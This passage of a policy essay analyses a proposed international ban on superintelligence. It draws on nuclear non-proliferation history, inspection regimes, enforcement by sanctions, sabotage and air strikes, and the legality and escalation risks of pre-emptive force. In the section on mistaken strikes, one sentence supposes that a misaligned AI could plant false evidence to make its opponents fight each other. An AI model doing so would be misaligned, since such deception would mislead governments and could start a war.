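The draft agreement borrows its declared sites, inspections and export controls from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the nuclear record as evidence that governments could maintain a ban on superintelligence for a long time. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity has managed nuclear proliferation fairly well for over eighty years, without the large-scale nuclear war that many experts predicted after 1945. They add that the United States even bombed Iran in June 2025 to disrupt its ability to make a nuclear weapon.

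Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows states can put a measure into effect, but does not show that the measure will work. MIRI is more confident in its summary of their report, writing that the international community "knows how to solve this kind of problem".

### The bargain and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and may keep them, but must not help anyone else get them. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

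The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that states must bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2021) complained that there had been no meaningful progress in the 25 years since. The complaint is too harsh about warhead numbers, because the United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but neither is close to giving up the rest. A ban on superintelligence would avoid this grievance because no state would be allowed to build it, though the United States and China would have more say than others in running the ban.

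The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then measure the material, compare it with the operator's records, and use cameras and seals to detect whether anyone moves it between visits. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors over 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

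This method works well only for what a state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material. Scher and colleagues count 144 states under such arrangements by June 2025. The agency also depends on intelligence from its members, as the draft agreement's technical body would.

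### How often the nuclear regime has failed

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Argentina, Brazil and South Korea began weapons programmes and stopped. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, because American protection gave several allies a reason to do without their own weapons.

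For a ban on superintelligence, what matters is the number of failures, not the number of states that complied. Since the NPT came into force, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have each built a first nuclear device. (Israel probably already had one.) Four failures in 56 years is one every 14 years. If a ban failed at that rate, its chance of lasting *n* years without a failure would be

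(1 − 1/14)ⁿ

which is about 11 percent for thirty years and 0.3 percent for eighty. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting eighty years, the ban could fail only about once every 760 years on average.

This means that a "pretty good job", as Yudkowsky and Soares describe the nuclear record, would not be nearly good enough for superintelligence. It is not a forecast, since governments might try much harder to stop a superintelligence than they tried to stop India.

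The record on use is much better, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But this is partly because nuclear states fear retaliation, which restrains them only after they have the weapon. If the book is right, that would be too late for superintelligence, because building it would already cause the catastrophe. Even for nuclear weapons, specialists doubt that such restraint will last. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that it is asking too much to believe that deterrence will work without fail for another eighty years.

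### India, Pakistan and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of nuclear technology. Pakistan built its centrifuges for enriching uranium with designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

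Other governments objected to these programmes but eventually tolerated them. In 2008 the Suppliers Group exempted India from one of its main rules. Scher and colleagues think governments could not tolerate a nonsignatory's superintelligence in the same way, because building even one would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Their agreement would deny chips to nonsignatories and allow force against them as a last resort. The NPT gives its members no right to use force against nonsignatories, and no outside power attacked the Indian, Pakistani or Israeli programme to stop it. The nuclear record is therefore a weak precedent for imposing a ban on states that never accepted it.

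Taiwan is a more encouraging case. It is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which would be important because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration, and the IAEA, using intelligence from member states, demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused. It froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003. After its first nuclear test, in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, which did not end the programme.

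Detection worked in this case, since inspectors noticed the discrepancy fourteen years before the test. Other governments had time to act but were unwilling to take any measure that would have been effective, because an attack could have started a war that devastated Seoul. Governments enforcing a ban on superintelligence would face the same problem with a well-armed state and might have much less warning. Sanctions imposed after a nuclear test can at least punish the violator and discourage others, but they would be useless after someone had built a superintelligence.

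The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. Governments still disagree about whether its exit was legal. The draft agreement requires a year's notice and makes a departing state give up its chips first, but a state that leaves to build a superintelligence is unlikely to hand them over voluntarily.

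### Iran

Governments have tried almost every available measure on Iran. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, and in 2010 Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran got relief from sanctions in return for accepting close inspection, enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, and keeping at most 300 kilograms of it. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

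Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement. The United States left the agreement anyway in 2018, after a change of president, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. A ban on superintelligence could collapse in the same way even if nobody cheated, and an eighty-year ban would have to survive twenty American presidential terms.

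Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, enriched up to 60 percent. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors would normally check such material every month.

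On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. As of November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* that the new war also damaged nuclear facilities. Iran now refuses to discuss inspections while under threat of attack, and the United States and three European powers accuse it of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects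 unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. On 23 November the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that Iran's parliament was ready to pass a law on leaving the NPT as soon as the country's leaders decided to.

Yudkowsky and Soares cited the June 2025 strike on Iran before most of this had happened. The strike is still good evidence that governments will use force to stop a dangerous programme, but poor evidence that force makes them more secure, because the attackers destroyed the equipment they knew about and lost track of the material that mattered most. Nobody knows whether Iran would have built a bomb if it had not been attacked.

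An attack on a data centre could have similar results. It would destroy chips that are hard to replace, but the project's methods and model weights might survive elsewhere. The attacked state might then expel inspectors from its other data centres. If a single failure is fatal, losing the ability to monitor the remaining chips could be worse than leaving the first site intact and under inspection.

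### Mechanisms from other treaties

Most members of the NPT accept inspection by an international agency. An agreement between the United States and China would more closely resemble the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which two rivals inspected each other. Scher compares decommissioning a data centre with decommissioning warheads under START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. Each side told the other where its weapons were and shared nearly all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights. The two sides also inspected each other hundreds of times in the first few years. Each phased out more than four thousand warheads under the treaty.

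The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles. For thirteen years it allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories and to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They could not enter the factories. Guards at a data centre could use the same method to stop anyone from removing racks of chips, but not to detect a forbidden training run. They would also have trouble stopping someone from taking a model, which can be sent over a network or carried out on a pocket-sized drive.

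Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. But in the convention's first 25 years, despite several accusations of cheating, no member demanded a challenge inspection, the procedure that the draft agreement copies. The right to demand such an inspection does little to deter cheating if governments find it too confrontational to use.

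States have also banned a weapon before it became common. An international protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. However, it does not prohibit developing or testing them, and a ban on superintelligence would have to work at that stage.

Agreements between rivals can also break down. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia dropped its own self-imposed limits in 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire in February 2026. NukeWatch's *Arms Control & Non-Proliferation* points out that without it, these weapons would be under no binding limits for the first time since the early 1970s.

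### Where the comparison holds and fails

Large AI projects are easier to detect than uranium enrichment. A centrifuge plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year may need only about 100 kilowatts, roughly as much as 100 H100s with their cooling. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a hundred times as much. Chip production also depends on a handful of companies, while many countries mine uranium. But nuclear work leaves physical evidence, and a training run leaves no such trace once the operator has erased the records. Inspectors can analyse uranium particles wiped from a surface to learn how far someone enriched the material, sometimes years later.

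Civilian uses are easier to separate from dangerous ones in nuclear technology than in AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons normally use about 90 percent, so inspectors can permit one and watch for the other. The draft agreement's limits on FLOP are meant to draw a similar line, but nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and better algorithms keep lowering it.

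AI also has far more users and looks less threatening. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another page of the online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that private companies are not allowed to enrich uranium without government oversight, even though cheap energy would be useful. They think the United States essentially destroyed its nuclear power industry through excessive regulation. They concede that people associate nuclear power with bombs and AI with harmless tools like ChatGPT, but they think this only means that people do not yet understand the danger. But the world had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki before it negotiated the NPT, and a ban on superintelligence would have to come before any comparable demonstration.

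Governments developed nuclear weapons themselves, and until 1964 the US government owned all the country's fissile material. Private companies own most AI chips and employ most of the leading researchers, so a ban would impose larger losses on politically influential businesses. Governments can still inspect privately owned facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

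Breakout time is how long a state that abandons the ban would need to build a superintelligence. Nobody can estimate it well, but it could be short, because the draft agreement leaves most AI chips working. At the speed assumed in the draft, a state that seized a data centre with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the size of the largest known site, could repeat the biggest training run of 2025 in about four days. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear agreement kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they prefer monitoring and enforcement.

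The clearest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a trained model can be copied. Khan's customers received designs and parts, but they still had to build centrifuges and enrich uranium, which took years. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If a forbidden project produced a dangerous model, a thief could copy it without anything going missing, and other states could run it without repeating the training.

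### Does a violator gain anything?

Nuclear weapons protect the state that builds them by making other countries more reluctant to attack it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a state that builds a superintelligence destroys itself along with everyone else. If they are right, a ban has an advantage that the NPT lacks, because every government would want to keep the ban out of self-interest. The online magazine Persuasion explains the difference by noting that people control nuclear weapons, whereas a superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives.

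This advantage depends on whether leaders believe the book's argument, not on whether the argument is right. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. But North Korea built them despite strong international opposition because it expected to control them. A government that expected to control a superintelligence might reason the same way.

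*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing in a way that does not require leaders to accept that extinction is nearly certain. It starts from beliefs that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If those beliefs are true, rivals would have reason to fight rather than let one state win, and the winner could still lose control of its AI. This gives a cautious leader good reason not to race openly, but it is less persuasive to a leader who expects to finish in secret and trusts the project's engineers.

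Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some state might be reckless enough to try to build superintelligence if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. That is close to the 10 percent risk on which Scher and colleagues base their case. A 10 percent risk may give governments good reason to agree to a ban, but it may not be enough to make each of them keep it, especially one that is losing a war or fears that a rival is already cheating.

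## Enforcing the ban on states that refuse it

Inspections can expose secret cheating but cannot stop a state that openly builds a forbidden data centre. Scher and colleagues propose responding to such a state with measures that begin with withholding chips and can end in military strikes.

### From export controls to air strikes

Members of the draft agreement would first withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from states that have not signed, and pursue smugglers. This carries little risk and could be very effective because the supply chain is concentrated. But it does nothing about chips a state already has, and it is less effective against a state with its own chip factories.

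Diplomacy, trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans would put more pressure on a state that went ahead anyway. But they would not physically stop the project, and they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth would have even more reason to endure them.

Members could also sabotage the project. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), by law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, describes one method, in which an attacker secretly corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong things. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, suggests that large pre-training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. But it leaves open whether a state could sabotage runs repeatedly, and warns that governments may not develop the methods in time. Developers who noticed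 the damage could return to an earlier saved copy of the model, so sabotage would often delay the project by only weeks or months.

The last measures are seizing chips, disabling facilities and destroying hardware by military force. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include Operation Desert Fox, a 1998 bombing campaign against Iraq. It came after Iraq failed to cooperate with the UN inspectors overseeing the destruction of its weapons of mass destruction.

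### What Article XII allows

The draft agreement calls sabotage, seizure and military action "protective actions". Under Article XII, any member may take them on its own, without a vote, but only if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. This applies even to states that never signed the agreement. Article XII does not define "credible evidence" or assign anyone to assess it beforehand.

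A member that acts has to respect several limits:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Unless time is short, members first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The member must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory or resources, change a government or pursue wider military aims.
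- It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, at the start or as soon as security permits.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, once the state has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

In return, the other members promise not to treat such an action as aggression or retaliate against it. Similar agreements usually don't mention the possibility of force. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, and because an explicit article can also restrict how members use force.

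The Executive Council reviews every protective action, but the review may come after the attack. If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand extra monitoring, make the state that attacked give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions against that state. Scher and colleagues hope that members will wait for a ruling before they act, since the agreement's procedure for disputes takes days rather than months. They accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

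The review is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries most able to carry out a strike, because each can veto the Council's findings. The earlier text of *Article XII* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is almost identical, but it also requires the council to report to a conference of all the members. Neither country can veto that council's findings, so it would be more likely to condemn a strike by a great power.

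### Leaving the agreement

Article XV of the draft agreement lets a state withdraw with a year's notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording of this condition comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice. During the year, the state must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI. It must also transfer all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still take protective action against it.

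Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. A government that left the agreement would, in effect, have to give up the means to do what it bans. A small state might comply, but if the United States left, it would have to surrender or disable a large part of the world's AI chips, and nobody could make it do so without a war.

Because of this problem, Scher and colleagues mention ways to make a departing state's chips useless without an attack. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them. Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. These measures would be much safer than air strikes, but each government would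 have to trust its rival not to shut down its data centres over an unrelated dispute. They also would not work against a nonsignatory whose chips never had such locks.

### The book's position on nuclear-armed states

In chapter 13 of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the United States, Britain, China and Russia take the danger seriously. Another nuclear power thinks the fear is childish and that advanced AI will make everyone rich, so it starts to build a data centre to advance AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say the worried powers should explain that the data centre frightens them, ask the country not to build it, and offer the country membership of the treaty on equal terms. If the country goes ahead anyway, they argue, the worried powers must destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional air strikes, even if the country threatens to answer with nuclear weapons, because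 "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article put the same position more starkly. He proposed air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary, and wrote that diplomats should make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on data centres, but the risk he accepted was that the other country would use nuclear weapons. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) rejects the readers' interpretation. He says a conventional missile would be enough, and calls the taboo against using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs of the period since the Second World War.

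The book drops the comparison between the two priorities and adds the request, the explanation and the invitation to join. It still accepts striking a nuclear power. The draft agreement is more detailed about evidence and limits, but Article XII does not mention nuclear-armed states. A member would have to decide for itself whether a strike that might start a nuclear war was "proportionate".

### Whether pre-emptive force would be legal

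The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. Corn and Jensen list three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or a state defends itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter and asserts that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes three views, Middle East Eye reports. The strictest view requires a state to wait until an attack has happened. The middle view also allows force when an attack is imminent. Some lawyers take "imminent" to mean about to happen, while others include cases where the attacker has the intent and capability to attack and the state has its last chance to prevent it. The most permissive view allows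 force against a threat that might develop later, but Milanovic considers such force unlawful under the UN Charter.

The idea of a last chance suits MIRI's argument, because nobody could defend themselves once a hostile superintelligence existed. But even this broad version requires someone who intends to attack. A government that builds a superintelligence to get rich does not intend to attack anyone, and in the book's account the result would be a disaster for that government too. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, which self-defence would require. They were writing about strategic competition. The danger of extinction would strengthen the case for action, but a research project would still not be an armed attack.

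Consent does little to justify the use of force either. Members of the agreement arguably accepted protective actions in advance, but even that is doubtful. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) notes that many lawyers regard the prohibition on force as a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by treaty. Nonsignatories have not consented at all, and a treaty creates no obligations for states outside it.

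Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The strike is a poor legal precedent because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it.

Security Council authorisation would be the soundest legal basis for using force. The four powers in the book's example hold four of the Council's five vetoes. If France, which holds the fifth, agreed and enough elected members voted in favour, the Council could authorise force against a state such as Pakistan or North Korea. A veto would prevent this if the holdout were France or a state that a permanent member wanted to protect. Article XII lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try first, but does not require a treaty member to wait for the Council's answer.

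Sabotage is easier to defend. Corn and Jensen think that some cyber operations, including most data poisoning, would fall below the level of force the UN Charter prohibits. A separate rule forbids states to coerce each other in matters that each may decide for itself. They think a carefully designed operation might avoid breaking that rule too. This would be harder under the draft agreement, because it openly aims to make other states give up a kind of AI development.

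Governments may tolerate an illegal strike if they sympathise with its purpose. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen write that international lawyers broadly agree that the American and Israeli attack on Iran that February was illegal. Yet many governments reacted mildly or even supported it, which Shany and Cohen see as a possible sign of a deeper crisis in international law. A reply in the same publication, *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, calls the attack a war of aggression and opposes their suggestion that the law should change to accommodate such strikes. If Shany and Cohen are right about how governments behave, a coalition could probably enforce an AI ban without a sound legal basis. But other governments could then count on the same tolerance for attacks that have little to do with AI.

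### Mistaken and pretextual strikes

A government that acts on "credible evidence" can be wrong even when its intelligence is good. Suppose nonsignatories have 1,000 large data centres, and five of them are working towards superintelligence. If intelligence agencies correctly flag 90 percent of the dangerous sites and wrongly flag 1 percent of the harmless ones, they would flag four or five dangerous sites and about ten harmless ones. Roughly two-thirds of the flagged sites would be harmless. False evidence would make this worse. A rival could plant it to provoke an attack on an enemy, and a misaligned AI could plant it to make its opponents fight each other.

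A suspected state could clear itself by letting inspectors in, and the draft agreement allows the Council to ask nonsignatories for information. These measures would prevent many mistaken attacks, but they would not stop a government that had already decided to attack. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, UN inspectors were working there and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Article XII forbids attacks that serve as a pretext for other aims, but the Council would judge an attacker's motives only after the attacker had judged them itself.

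Even a strike on the right building could kill people who have nothing to do with the project. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes reports from March that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, in what was believed to be the first direct military attack on a large American cloud company. The attack shows that data centres are easy enough to hit, but the same building may hold the records of hospitals and banks. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects, as well as strikes on military targets that would do excessive harm to civilians. Article XII is looser because it makes an exception for "mission requirements".

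A data centre's staff are another obstacle to striking it. *Clouds of war*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that civilians lose their protection from attack if they take a direct part in hostilities, but treats it as unsettled whether running a data centre with both civilian and military uses would count. The engineers of a purely commercial AI project would have an even stronger claim to protection. A warning before a strike would let them leave, but they could take the model's weights with them.

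### Escalation and the limits of a treaty

The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a hostile review of the book, argues that the plan itself would have a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war. It also argues that the great powers are unlikely to trust one another as much as the plan requires. China, for example, might well object if the United States attacked North Korea over AI research.

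An ultimatum could also accelerate the AI development it was meant to stop. Suppose China told the United States to close its AI data centres within six months or see them bombed. The American government would probably refuse, because giving in would invite further demands. It might speed up its AI programme and move its chips to places that are harder to hit. China would then have to back down or attack a nuclear power. A threat from a broad coalition would be more intimidating and look less like one rival trying to hold another back, but a proud or frightened government could respond in the same way.

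Some critics argue more broadly that a treaty cannot do what Yudkowsky and Soares ask. If superintelligence would kill everyone but also promises enormous wealth, they say, only something like a world government could suppress it. Defenders answer that a few powerful states would only have to agree to destroy any large data centre they cannot monitor, and could leave almost everything else to national governments. This is a good reply when the states that refuse to sign are weak. It is weaker when one of them has nuclear weapons, because the treaty gives the coalition an agreed policy but cannot make its members willing to fight.

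### Whether warnings would make force unnecessary

The main reply to the danger of escalation is that governments are less likely to fight if they know in advance what will cause a war. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* mentions a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he misread polite British warnings as conciliatory, and that Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 after a similar misunderstanding. Yudkowsky therefore wants the threat stated plainly. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, diplomats should tell its government that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He does not think North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since it probably knows how that would end.

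Plain warnings would be better than vague ones, but they do not always work. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council gave it until 15 January 1991 to withdraw and authorised force if it did not. Saddam understood the warning but kept his troops there, because he either doubted the coalition's resolve or preferred war to a humiliating retreat.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* also defends this kind of force on principle. Yudkowsky wrote it after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and much of it explains why private violence is wrong and could not stop AI. He argues that a law threatens force that people can predict and avoid. People know that the police will leave them alone if they pay their taxes, and a government would likewise know that nobody will bomb its data centres if it accepts inspection.

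Article XII only partly fits this description. A government can easily learn that unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents are forbidden, but it would struggle to predict which member will act, on what evidence or how soon, because each member may decide for itself. Domestic law is predictable largely because courts apply it and the police answer to the courts. Requiring the Council's approval for any non-urgent strike would bring Article XII closer to Yudkowsky's ideal, though the United States and China could then each block such a strike on an ally.

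Yudkowsky and Soares expect few governments to defy a coalition enforcing the ban. They think leaders who understood the danger would not want to. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that even a leader who disagreed would probably not "try their luck" against an alliance of great powers acting in fear for their lives. They add that saving the human race would justify limited military action, or even war if the other country escalated.

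MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) is less optimistic about deterrence. It compares the ban to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, or China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. It argues that such coalitions exist to defeat a threat rather than deter it. It says that the promise of wealth and power may plausibly attract some powerful actors too strongly for anyone to deter them, so the coalition must make it impossible for them to build a superintelligence.

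That is hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' claim, made the same month, that deterrence is essential to the agreement. Both can be true if deterrence works on most governments and the coalition physically stops the rest, but then the reassurance that nobody will test the coalition does not apply to the most dangerous cases. The historical comparison also has a weakness, which *The Coalition* partly admits. Nazi Germany and Japan were visible enemies that had already invaded other countries, which is a much more obvious reason to go to war than a data centre that has harmed nobody.

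### A nuclear power builds a data centre

Suppose a nuclear-armed state that is outside the agreement and has no permanent seat on the Security Council starts building a data centre for 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips cost about $3 billion, and the site needs roughly 100 megawatts. Satellites would probably detect it during construction, leaving months for diplomacy. The coalition explains its fears, invites the state to join and offers to let the data centre run existing models under inspection. The state refuses because its leaders think the danger is a fantasy.

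The coalition then cuts off chips. If the state still needs to import most of them, the project probably fails. Few governments have to believe in the danger for this to work, because only the handful of countries that make chips and chip-making equipment have to cooperate. If the state already has the chips, whether bought before the ban or smuggled in, the coalition turns to sanctions, which depend on many more governments. A neighbour that does not believe in the danger has little reason to give up trade worth billions, so it may keep trading.

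Once running, the data centre would exceed the limit on training within three hours and could match the largest run of 2025 in about two months, leaving little time to stop it. Sabotage could spoil a run or two whatever the state's leaders believe, but they might treat it as an act of war and would improve their security afterwards.

Finally, the coalition sets a date for an air strike, and the state threatens nuclear retaliation. Let *b* be the chance that the data centre would produce a superintelligence if left alone, *k* the chance that the superintelligence would kill everyone, and *s* the share of that risk that a strike would remove. Let *w* be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *h* the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. Leaving other effects aside, the strike is worthwhile if

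*b* × *k* × *s* > *w* × *h*

Suppose *b* is 20 percent, a strike would halve the risk, the chance of nuclear war is 5 percent and such a war would be half as bad as extinction. The right side is then 2.5 percent. If *k* is close to 1, as the book argues, the left side is about 10 percent and the coalition should strike. If *k* is 10 percent, the left side is 1 percent and it should not. These numbers are invented, and backing down would also encourage other states to build, which adds to the case for striking. But the example shows that a *k* of 10 percent, which may be enough to justify signing a ban, may not be enough to justify enforcing it against a nuclear power.

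The other state's leaders can do the same calculation. They don't have to believe that superintelligence is deadly in order to give way, but they do have to believe that the coalition thinks so. If presidents and ministers in the coalition have publicly put the risk at 10 percent, or still disagree about it among themselves, the state may reasonably expect them to back down. A clear warning would not change that, because the state's leaders would understand it but doubt that the coalition was willing to act.

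## Getting the United States, China and other states to agree

Threats against a state that refuses the ban are credible only if powerful governments have already joined. Scher and colleagues build the coalition around the United States and China because most frontier AI development takes place there and because no ban could work if either stayed out. They expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly all other states, including reluctant ones.

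### The Executive Council and its vetoes

The Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. It also appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The technical body tracks chips, checks how people use them, oversees the research restrictions and collects information from members. The two Council members fund the regular budget. Other states have no vote, but the Council can invite them to its discussions and show them sensitive information.

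The Council acts only by consensus, so either member can block a decision. Either member can also overturn a decision of the technical body. When the two disagree, the existing rules generally stay in place. Sales of chip-making equipment need consensus even within a member state, so China and the United States could each stop the other's factories from buying new machines.

A dispute over appointments could do more damage. If the two countries could not agree on a new Director-General, the technical body would have no head, and nobody else can change the limits immediately in an emergency. The draft does not specify who would take over. A rule keeping the outgoing Director-General in office until the Council chooses a successor would mostly solve this.

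Amendments take effect for every member once the Council agrees on them. Other states can suggest changes, but the Council can ignore them. By contrast, an amendment to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it. A country such as India or France might hesitate to sign a treaty that two other governments could rewrite, especially since leaving would mean giving up its large chip clusters.

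Scher and colleagues allow for more Council members and expect states to bargain over the seats. But each new member would also have a veto. If every member independently supported nine out of ten proposals, a Council of two would pass 81 percent of them and a Council of five would pass 59 percent.

### What other states would gain

The main inducement to join is access to chips. Only members may own large clusters or make AI chips, and the technical body would normally approve sales between members. Under Article VI, members also need the body's authorisation to sell a nonsignatory any advanced computer chip, which the draft defines as one made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That includes the processors in phones and laptops, so a nonsignatory that assembles these products could run short of parts.

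A country with no leading AI company would give up little by signing, because nobody there is training models above the limit. A country that hopes to build its own AI industry would give up much more. It might also see little reason to join, because the draft lets people in nonsignatory states rent monitored chips in member states over the internet. Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could end this access and also block the use of AI models from abroad. That would put more pressure on governments but also punish people who had no say in the decision not to join.

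They also mention security as a possible benefit, but none of the articles contains a promise to defend a member from attack. A defense commitment like the one the United States gives its allies might be persuasive, but states would have to negotiate it separately.

Access to American chips could be China's strongest incentive to join. The presumption in favour of sales between members would cover exports to China that the United States now restricts. The United States could still veto those sales, but China would then give up large training runs and still be short of chips to run existing models. So far, American policy has moved away from such sales. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips shortly before a summit with China in November 2026.

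### Taiwan

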